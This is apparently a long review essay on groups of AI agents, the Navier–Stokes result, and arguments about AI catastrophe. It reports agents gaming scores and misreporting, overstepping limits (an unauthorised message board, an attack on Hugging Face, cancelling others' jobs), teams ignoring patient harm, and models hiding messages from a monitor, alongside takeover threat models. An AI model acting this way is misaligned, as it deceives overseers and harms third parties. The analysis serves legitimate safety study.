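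Single agents are still uneven, but their success now depends less on how long a task is than on what kind it is. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of jobs launching training runs and 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. Agents are particularly weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

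This helps the patchwork hypothesis only if different agents have different gaps. If every leading model is poor at choosing a research direction, connecting a thousand of them will not supply the missing judgement, just as more attempts do not help a firm if none of its members could have the idea. People can supply that judgement, and so far they mostly have. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For November's GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One said that a main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

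Deliberate, concentrated projects have produced the strongest AI systems, which is evidence against the idea that general ability will arise by accident. OpenAI and Anthropic set out to build such systems, hired people to do it and spent vast sums on computing. These projects can still produce unplanned abilities, like GPT-2's French, and more capable models may have more important ones. But these abilities would be by-products of a plan to build general ability.

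The same record partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Models that learn from an enormous body of human writing, and algorithms that improve through many small changes, fit Hanson's view of where ability comes from. But the place where that ability accumulates looks more like Yudkowsky's local project. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) summarises a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. Engelbart's tools never produced such a speedup for his team. Still, a doubling of speed is far from Yudkowsky's cascade, and Anthropic is not alone, since OpenAI's agents are also taking over research tasks.

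AGI could still emerge from a network of AI agents without anyone planning it, but this is less likely than it was in December 2025. A network can be the first general system only if none of its members is already general, and individual agents are improving quickly. The connections between them would have to improve even faster. The argument may apply better beyond AGI, where it concerns how much a group adds to members that are already capable. Companies deliberately assembled the groups of agents that have solved hard problems so far.

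Unnoticed capability, on the other hand, looks more likely than it did a year ago. According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, although the company was openly trying to automate its research. People inside the company had a much better view. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had continued at its old rate apart from one jump, and only data on unreleased models showed otherwise. Outsiders still cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of what the evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together.

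## What have large groups of AI agents done so far?

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that they do if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid.

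OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company's researchers assigned all the open Millennium problems and a few others to agents running a new, unreleased model. They divided the agents into groups whose members could send each other messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that the fluid's flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can blow up. Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, concerning the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's resistance to flow).

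The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and wrote new prompts based on them. A group that had received this help found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form that a computer could check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Because people chose the problems, moved the agents and decided when groups should share ideas, this was a deliberate project, unlike the spontaneous kind of patchwork AGI.

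The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so they did a lot of work between messages.

OpenAI reported no attempt on Navier–Stokes by a single agent, so it is unclear how many agents the proof needed. At the same speed, one agent would take about 100 years to match the work of 10,000 agents over 88 hours. It might have needed less time, because some of the group's work must have been duplicated or unproductive. The Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours, or seven months for one agent. Small human teams using AI have also made progress on related problems. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already solved a version of the Euler problem with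 an outside force. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before it found its proof, while OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released.

The agents solved a problem that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. That is far beyond the individual bar, but success on one problem is not enough to meet the organisation bar.

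### Groups against single agents

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of grouping from the strength of the model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, giving groups and single agents the same tools and a matched amount of computation. In some groups the members worked separately and a program joined their answers. In others they debated, reported to an orchestrator or did both.

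| Task | Single agent's score | Best type of group | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

The financial tasks suited groups because one agent could read company filings while another read the news. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, put the stone in place and make the wall. The groups split these steps among several agents and used up their limited computation on coordination. Groups whose members worked separately did worst, scoring 17%.

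The researchers also proposed, as a rule of thumb, that groups help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and make results worse when it succeeds more often. If this is right, a better model needs less help on any given task, but there will always be harder tasks where groups could help.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in about 7,950 customer service conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The teams had an orchestrator, a policy adviser and an agent that worked with the database. In the main analysis, the teams' success rate averaged 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Even in the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the teams' success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. With no limit on computation, the teams at best matched the single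 agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

However, the orchestrator in these teams had to plan without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was ordered to change records, it failed to follow the order exactly about three quarters of the time. A human manager who had never seen the company's software might also do badly. The results are therefore strong evidence against this team but much weaker evidence against teams in general. They do show that the 45% rule is unsafe to apply without testing, and Yang and Shi note that the statistical effect behind the rule did not hold up when the researchers who proposed it ran a stricter check.

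There is also a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to do well. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) calls the right answer Y, everything a single agent has available C, and the messages that a group makes from this material M. It then applies a standard result from information theory:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a file can't contain a clue that wasn't in the file, so an agent that has the whole file and uses it perfectly does at least as well as one that has only the summary. But real models overlook things in long documents, and no model can read 130 billion tokens at once. The argument is therefore strongest for jobs small enough for one agent to keep track of.

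Even specialization may not require separate agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of skills could perform about as well as a group while using far fewer tokens. This stopped working when the library had too many easily confused skills, although sorting them into a hierarchy helped.

### Copies that make the same choice

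Groups of agents often consist of copies of one model, which makes shared mistakes more likely. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services or wait. One service could complete six jobs and the other could complete two, so a group could complete at most eight. A group completes only six jobs if all nine agents choose the larger service, but averages 7.4 if each agent chooses at random with the best possible odds.

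The researchers gave all nine members of some groups the same number, and gave each member of other groups a different one. Two of the models chose each service about equally often either way, but the groups with different numbers completed markedly more jobs. Each agent's own number worked like a private dice roll, which let agents with the same habits make different choices.

Shared warnings can cause the same problem. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that agents and people responded to a traffic forecast in opposite ways. In one mixed group, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. Avoiding a road because of a warning can be sensible for one driver, but it works badly when thousands of copies of an agent reason the same way.

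OpenAI's researchers seem to have tried to avoid this problem on Navier–Stokes, since they gave the groups different versions of the question and encouraged them to try different approaches.

### Is a single model already a society?

If disagreement is useful, a single model might be able to supply it. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that models which reason at length before answering already conduct a debate between several points of view, a "society of thought". They see this as part of a longer history in which intelligence grows through social organisation. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the whole economy.

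Most of their evidence about models comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, then used another AI model to look for signs of conversation in the written reasoning. The reasoning models more often asked and answered their own questions, changed perspective and reconciled opposing views, even after the researchers accounted for the models' longer answers.

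The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside a small model that accompanied expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened this pattern, the model's success rate at a number game rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. In one round, for example, it had to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. (One answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) In other experiments, models rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting produced more self-questioning over time. Models that had first practised on dialogues also improved faster than those that had practised on monologues, especially early in training.

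This is good evidence that a conversational style can help a model reason, but weaker evidence that the model contains a society. The AI judge could usually tell speakers apart in transcripts of human debates, but that does not show that a model's reasoning contains separate speakers. The researchers estimate that about a fifth of the gain from strengthening the "Oh!" pattern came through habits that need no second speaker, such as checking work and setting intermediate goals. A model's written reasoning is also not always a reliable record of how it reached its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

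Even if the claim is right, it is a reason to use fewer agents, because a model that can generate opposing arguments on its own gets some of the benefit of a debate without losing information in messages to other agents.

### The group that nobody set up

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks formed a large group that nobody had planned. Each agent was in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it separate from the others. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what happened between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

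One agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and started an unauthorised message board. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually used it to help each other cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some wanted the solutions to particular tasks, or access to computers and accounts.

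A test of one isolated agent could easily have missed this danger. If each agent had a one-in-500 chance of finding a way to cheat, at least one of 1,200 agents would find it about 91% of the time, and a message board would make it available to all of them. Unlike patchwork AGI, the group did not need members with different skills. One internal model produced most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced roughly 5%.

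It is harder to say whether the group was itself an agent. It had shared records and joint projects, and one member organised much of the research into cheating. But most members had similar tasks and could expect the group's discoveries to help with their own, so their individual aims explain much of what the group did. Those aims don't explain as well why some agents let others recruit them to give up their own attempts and gather information for the "collective". That looks more like pursuit of a group goal, but nobody has tested whether the group as a whole would have adapted if its actions had had different effects.

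The investigation covered a single week and about 1,300 transcripts, and did not address questions about OpenAI's safeguards. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so an unplanned group can last for months.

### Safe members, less safe teams

Teams that people set up on purpose can also behave worse than their members would alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. One task was to raise the profits of a regional bank, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. On average, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on the business goals and worse on ethics than a single agent using the same model.

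This was partly because, when some agents refused to help with a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. As a result, the group was less likely than a single agent to refuse in its final proposal. But excluding all refusals left about 78% of the difference in ethics scores on the consulting tasks.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 a patient. This was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average to at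 least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many deaths to risk to save money.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower, and with the two weakest models the difference was about five points or less. But on another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. So a developer can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that is safe at one task will be safe at another.

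The sepsis teams suffered from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer wrote one part of the program, so teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data. Agents that noticed the program missing sick patients were more likely to ignore the problem, make excuses for it or leave it to someone else. Across all the models, single agents' programs caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams' programs. This difference shrank to about four points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained much less of the difference on the news task.

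The most reliable remedy was for the manager to both write down safety requirements for the whole system and give one programmer the authority to fix any part of it. Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The study used only Anthropic's models, so teams built on other models may respond differently.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents that didn't share a goal. Each agent served a different person, and all of them needed the same limited resource. The paper compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, using five models and 77 scenarios. In one setting, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team whose members could send messages and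 7% for a team that couldn't communicate.

Larger teams left more members idle. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents using GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without permission. This usually went with a better result for the group, although the people who owned those jobs might not have considered it better.

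In another setting, agents tried to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The researchers spread the facts about some patients across several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed such a patient, some agent had all the facts by the end, but the team didn't act on them. Better instructions raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. The coordinator seems not to have had those instructions, so the result shows that separate agents can do very well, but not that they are better than a coordinator.

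Unlike the agents in these failures, those in the July incident organised themselves without any help. This may be because a trick for cheating is still useful after an agent shares it, whereas computing time and appointments run out. Agents can work together easily when one's success takes nothing from the others, but they need rules or a leader when they compete for something limited.

### How much is due to the group?

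On Navier–Stokes, the ability probably came mostly from the model and the speed mostly from the group. OpenAI launched the project after seeing that its new model performed much better, and only about 100 agents were enough for the Euler problem. But without many agents working at once, the same amount of work would have taken about a century. A single agent that could find an answer in principle may therefore be too slow to help someone who needs it soon.

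It is hard to tell afterwards how much of the result came from the number of agents and how much from the ability of each one. When each agent has only a small chance of finding the answer, doubling that chance helps about as much as doubling the number of agents, though no number of agents is enough if the chance is zero. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of its model during the work, so the agents in the group changed.

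The controlled experiments do not suggest that grouping agents plays a larger role. The biggest gain was on financial analysis tasks meant for a junior analyst, where grouping raised the score from 35% to 63%. None showed a group beating the best human at a task where a single agent with the same model could not. But the experiments used small groups and mostly weaker models, so they are a poor guide to what 10,000 copies of a much stronger model can do.

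The most direct test would be to give the Navier–Stokes problem to one agent, 100 agents and 10,000 agents using the same model, and then to 10,000 agents using an older model. This would be expensive today. OpenAI put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task could fall by at least a factor of four a year. If so, a run that cost $4 million in 2026 would cost about $1,000 in 2032, and outsiders with access to a similar model could run the comparison themselves.

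## Can a system that is not an agent cause a catastrophe?

A catastrophe here means harm from which humanity might never recover, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control over its future. A group of AI agents that can solve a famous mathematical problem could also do a great deal of harm, but most arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe start with what an AI would want and only then cover what it could do. If only agents with bad aims are dangerous, a market or a network of AI agents should be fairly safe as long as nothing in it has such aims.

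### The usual argument

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the usual argument in three steps before criticising it.

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. Customers will pay for systems that do, and training may produce them by accident. A system with inconsistent preferences also has a reason to tidy them up. Someone who would pay a penny to swap a pear for an apple, another to swap the apple for an orange and a third to swap the orange for a pear will lose money for ever.
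2. Those goals will probably be disastrous for people, because it is hard to specify what people value and hard to make a trained system adopt any particular goal.
3. Systems with such goals will take control, either quickly, through new technology or self-improvement, or slowly, by accumulating money and influence.

The second step depends most on agency. Money, energy and freedom from interference usually help a system get more of what it wants, whatever that is. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle for red cubes, but they would still compete for the energy to make them. A pocket calculator doesn't compete with anyone for energy, because it isn't trying to bring anything about.

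The third step needs an agent only in its fast version, which involves a plan to seize power. In a slower version, money and influence could gradually shift to AI systems because people keep handing them decisions.

Grace adds that the second step requires more than ordinary agency. The system would have to come close to taking every worthwhile opportunity to get more of what it wants. People don't behave this way, and for someone looking for romance, conquering the universe would take far more effort than it was worth. She also imagines a household robot that runs on a huge list of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy for years without looking for a strange new way to do so.

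### The same argument about corporations

Grace then applies the argument about AI systems to corporations. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. A corporation that pursues only revenue can be useful for a while and then use its influence against the public. Nobody has a reliable way to give it exactly the goals the public would choose, and it has far more money and ability than any single person. By the same reasoning, we should expect corporations to destroy humanity or gradually take control of its future.

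They have done neither. Grace thinks they cause real problems that people and other organised groups can keep under control, "for some definition of 'under control'". She argues that if the premises are true of corporations and the conclusion is false, the argument must be missing a premise. Perhaps corporations are tolerable because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to be worse. In that case, anyone making the argument about AI has to say so and show that AI is different. Grace doesn't conclude that AI is safe.

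The comparison with corporations is a good test of the argument but weak evidence about the size of the risk. If corporations had a 10% chance of ruining the world each century, the world would still have a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of surviving four centuries. Whether corporations are "under control" also depends on whose control is meant. The English East India Company ruled much of India with its own army until the British government took over in 1858.

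### What might make AI different?

A firm's staff live in the same world as everyone else, so a catastrophe the firm causes could harm them too. An engineer told to falsify a safety test can refuse, leak the real results or resign. Firms are also poor at work that they can't divide among their staff, and their departments often pursue conflicting goals. No firm can copy its best employee or make its staff think ten times as fast.

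Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein made some of these points in a 2022 reply to Grace. They argued that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because it employs relatively few people, who only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate. (A firm with two million staff employs about one person in 4,000 worldwide.) By contrast, they expect AI developers to keep building more capable systems until some could overpower everyone, partly because of competition. For example, if one party wins elections by using an AI to place advertisements, winning becomes harder once the other party has one too, so both parties will want a better one.

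They also responded to the example of the robot that runs on reflexes, arguing that reflexes may be enough for tidying a house, but that a system that reliably does what all of humanity has failed to do must find methods nobody has found. Many such methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people.

This reply supplies the missing premise that AI's abilities can grow far beyond those of any firm. It is less certain that they will outgrow people's defences, because, as Grace points out, people get better tools too. An AI artist that would have been far faster than a person in 2015 might barely have beaten a person using the art software of 2022. But an attacker's small numbers don't offer much protection, since the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers.

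Another reply is that states are a better comparison than firms, because they are the most powerful organisations people have built. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them, and some have brought disaster on millions of people. But no government has ruled everyone or lasted for ever. The record of states doesn't clearly support either side.

Governments' power over firms makes their record less reassuring. One reason no company has its own nuclear weapons is that governments wouldn't allow it. Corporations show how profit-seeking collectives behave under a stronger authority, so they provide little evidence of how a collective stronger than any state would behave.

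### A firm staffed by AI agents

Most of these differences between AI and firms shrink or disappear if AI agents do the firm's work.

| What restrains an ordinary firm | With AI agents as staff |
|---|---|
| Staff can refuse, resign or tell the press | Weaker: agents sometimes refuse, but others can carry on without them |
| Staff need food, clean air and wages | Gone, except for owners and customers |
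| Nobody can copy the best employee | Gone |
| Staff work at human speed | Mostly gone, though deliveries and laboratory tests still take time |
| Departments pull in different directions | Partly remains: teams of agents still coordinate badly |
| The state is stronger | Remains, as long as the authorities can find and stop the firm |

Refusal is a much weaker safeguard when the workers are copies of one model. Suppose each of 1,000 employees independently has a 1% chance of reporting a dangerous plan. The chance that at least one of them reports it is more than 99.99% (1 − 0.99^1000). If the employees are instead 1,000 copies of one model that all react the same way, the chance stays at about 1%. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that such failures are hard to spot because a manager sees only that every agent checked the work and agreed.

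Speed weakens supervision by an organization's leaders. If the agents work ten times as fast as human staff, a board that meets once a month has ten months' worth of decisions to review at each meeting.

A firm like this could still be harmless, since people may give it modest goals and its owners can switch the agents off. But the good behaviour of human firms is poor evidence that it would be, because it would lack much of what kept those firms in check. Grace's objection is therefore a better argument against the claim that any powerful goal-seeking organisation must be ruinous than for the claim that automated firms are safe.

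### Is the fear of AI really a fear of capitalism?

The likeness between AI and corporations can also be used to argue that people worry about the wrong thing. Elon Musk had warned that even an AI built to pick strawberries might destroy civilisation to grow more of them. Ted Chiang replied in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) that technology companies already behave this way, since they try to grow as fast as possible and wipe out their competitors. He wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, 2017). He also found it ironic that people wanted to give AI good values when society had never made sure that Facebook's or Amazon's goals served the public (quoted by the Twitter user axbom).

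In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepted that companies resemble the AI people worry about. Facebook's employees know that people value friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on this knowledge. A future AI could likewise understand what people value without pursuing it. But Alexander argued that the resemblance is no evidence that such an AI will never exist. A fusion power station would resemble a star, but nobody takes this as proof that engineers can't build the station. He added that the worry about AI began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky and reached Silicon Valley's billionaires later, so the billionaires' characters can't explain it.

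Alexander is right about the logic. If anything, an existing system that ignores what its own members know to be valuable makes the fear of AI more plausible. But several commenters on his post thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was mainly attacking capitalism, not arguing that AI was safe. A later interview, quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, supports this reading. In it, Chiang said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it.

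On that reading, the two concerns are connected, because companies build most advanced AI and their incentives help determine what it does. Grace uses the comparison with corporations more carefully than Chiang, because she uses their record to test an argument rather than to diagnose the people who make it.

### How groups fail

The debate so far has been about a single powerful system, whether that is an AI or a firm. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. They name three kinds of failure:

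- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals end up with a result that they could all have improved on.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

An experiment with two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, demonstrates miscoordination. One version was trained on the American rule that drivers move right for an ambulance, and the other was trained to move left, as in India. Pairs without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while pairs with it failed in 31, even though each model followed a sensible rule and both had the goal of letting the ambulance through.

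Shared standards can prevent this kind of failure. *Institutional AI*, a 2026 paper on governing groups of agents, argues that conflict and collusion are harder to prevent because they can benefit the agents involved. It predicts that even agents trained to avoid such behaviour will engage in it if the reward is high enough. More capable models should coordinate better, but this could also make them better at colluding.

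Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, lack of trust, security weaknesses and emergent agency. Only emergent agency involves a group acquiring abilities or goals that its members lack. In early 2025 they knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a clearly risky collective agent. OpenAI's agents may have formed one when they used a message board to organise an attack in July 2026, but this is unclear. The other six factors can cause harm whether or not the group is an agent.

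### Runaway interaction

In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. If one program always charges 27% more than the other, and the other always charges 0.2% less than the first, a $50 book will reach $24 million after about 55 rounds. Nobody paid the price, and each program was following its instructions.

The stock market crash of 6 May 2010, known as the Flash Crash, was much more serious. According to the official findings reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the main American share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Hammond and colleagues put the temporary loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

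Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' explanation of the flash crash. An asset manager had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began trading them back and forth with each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

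The selling program was set to sell at 9% of trading volume, so 27,000 contracts' worth of this trading would allow it to sell about 2,400 more, even though the fast traders had taken on only 200 overall. More selling could then lead the fast traders to pass more contracts back and forth. Prices steadied after an automatic five-second pause in E-Mini trading.

CME, which runs the E-Mini market, objected to the official explanation because the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that others in the industry also had doubts. Later research concluded that high-frequency traders had contributed to the crash but hadn't caused it. None of these explanations requires the market to have had a goal of its own.

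Automated systems could also cause harm that, unlike a fall in share prices, can't be reversed. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines a "flash war" between two countries that each use AI to detect attacks and retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In another version, people make the final decision but believe a false alarm.

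Human supervision failed in this way in a smaller case in 2003, when an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. According to Hammond and colleagues, the operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Runaway interaction could therefore plausibly cause a catastrophe if it involved nuclear weapons. The actual cases are far smaller, and keeping automated systems away from launch decisions would remove much of the danger.

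### Pursuit of a proxy

A crash is obvious within minutes, but a system that optimizes a proxy can do harm for years while every metric its owners track improves. Suppose a social network earns €1 for each hour a person spends on it, and that person's daily benefit is 4h − h², where h is the number of hours spent per day.

| Hours a day | Company's income | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1 | 3 |
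| 2 | €2 | 4 |
| 3 | €3 | 3 |
| 4 | €4 | 0 |
| 5 | €5 | −5 |

Using the software for two hours instead of one helps both the company and the user. Each extra hour after that still helps the company but leaves the user worse off. The software can do this harm without a plan to hurt anyone, just by keeping whatever changes make people stay longer.

This curve suggests another reason the record of corporations could mislead us. Present-day firms may do more good than harm partly because they aren't very good at maximising their proxies. A much more capable system could keep increasing the same proxy past the point where doing so helps people. The attack on Hugging Face hints at how harmful this could be, since many of OpenAI's agents joined it to get a better score.

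The harm from a proxy usually stays tolerable as long as someone notices it and can change the target, as Google's engineers did when content farms exploited its search ranking. A catastrophe would probably require the harm to be hidden or irreversible, or the people who profit from the proxy to be powerful enough to block any change. Plenty of evidence shows that proxies cause ordinary harm, but the claim that they could cause a catastrophe is still a conjecture.

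### Higher prices without an agreement

Pricing programs can raise prices without anyone agreeing to do so. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day if both charge a high price and €600 if both charge a low one. A station that cuts its price alone earns €1,300 a day until its rival responds. If the rival takes ten days to respond, the station earns an extra €3,000 before then. If the rival's program responds within minutes, the station gains almost nothing before both drop to €600 a day. Programs that learn by trial and error can therefore learn not to cut prices.

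Something like this seems to have happened in Germany, where many petrol stations adopted such programs from 2017. Assad and colleagues (summarised by Hammond and colleagues) found that the programs raised stations' margins over wholesale prices by 9% where they had competitors, and by 28% where there were exactly two stations. The price drivers paid rose by a smaller percentage. If a station keeps 8 cents of a €1.40 litre, a 28% larger margin adds about 2 cents to the price. The study is still strong evidence that separate programs can learn to keep prices high in a real market.

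A more serious danger than higher petrol prices is that AI systems could learn to cooperate where people rely on them to check each other. Some safety methods use one AI model to watch another, and these methods fail if the two models work together. Motwani and colleagues asked models to pass hidden messages in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 couldn't do it at all. The researchers told the models to hide the messages, so the experiment doesn't show that models would do this unprompted. Still, the result makes it risky to count two AI checks as two independent safeguards.

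### Power for whoever is in charge

A collective can also be dangerous when it does exactly what its leaders want. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that "superintelligence" already describes human culture, and that AI mainly changes what governments, companies and communities can do. In a 2015 book chapter, she predicted that cheaper monitoring would lead to more control even if people's desire to control others stayed the same.

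If a secret police force has 1,000 officers who can each track ten people's calls and movements, it can watch 10,000 people. If software lets each officer track 10,000, the force can watch ten million. Bryson adds that as the models improve, they need less information about a person to predict what that person will do. Rulers who can predict elections, or how a law will affect their own families, may also have less reason to make laws that are fair to everyone.

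As an everyday example, she says that parents in Britain and the United States face arrest for leaving children alone for even a few minutes. She suggests this is partly because watching other people has become easier, though she accepts that growing wealth may have made people value each life more. The example is therefore only weak evidence for her theory. She also expects better communication to help people cooperate against threats such as pandemics.

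In this route, the people in charge are agents, but the software and the organisation need no aims of their own. It could plausibly lead to catastrophe, because governments have already done enormous harm with less capable tools. Past rulers needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. A government whose AI agents did most of this work would have less to fear from refusal, and its rule might be much harder to end.

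### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. Someone who stops to look in a shop window will catch up, and different people may lead along the way, but the group still arrives. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it keeps going whichever agents carry out the steps.

In Critch's main example, companies begin to use software that does most of a manager's job. Companies that refuse to do so fall behind, and the automated ones increasingly trade with each other. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that they are doing any harm. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. In another version, software replaces the engineers first and the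 managers later, but the outcome is the same because competition drives both. Critch concludes that making one company safe, or shutting it down, might not be enough to prevent this.

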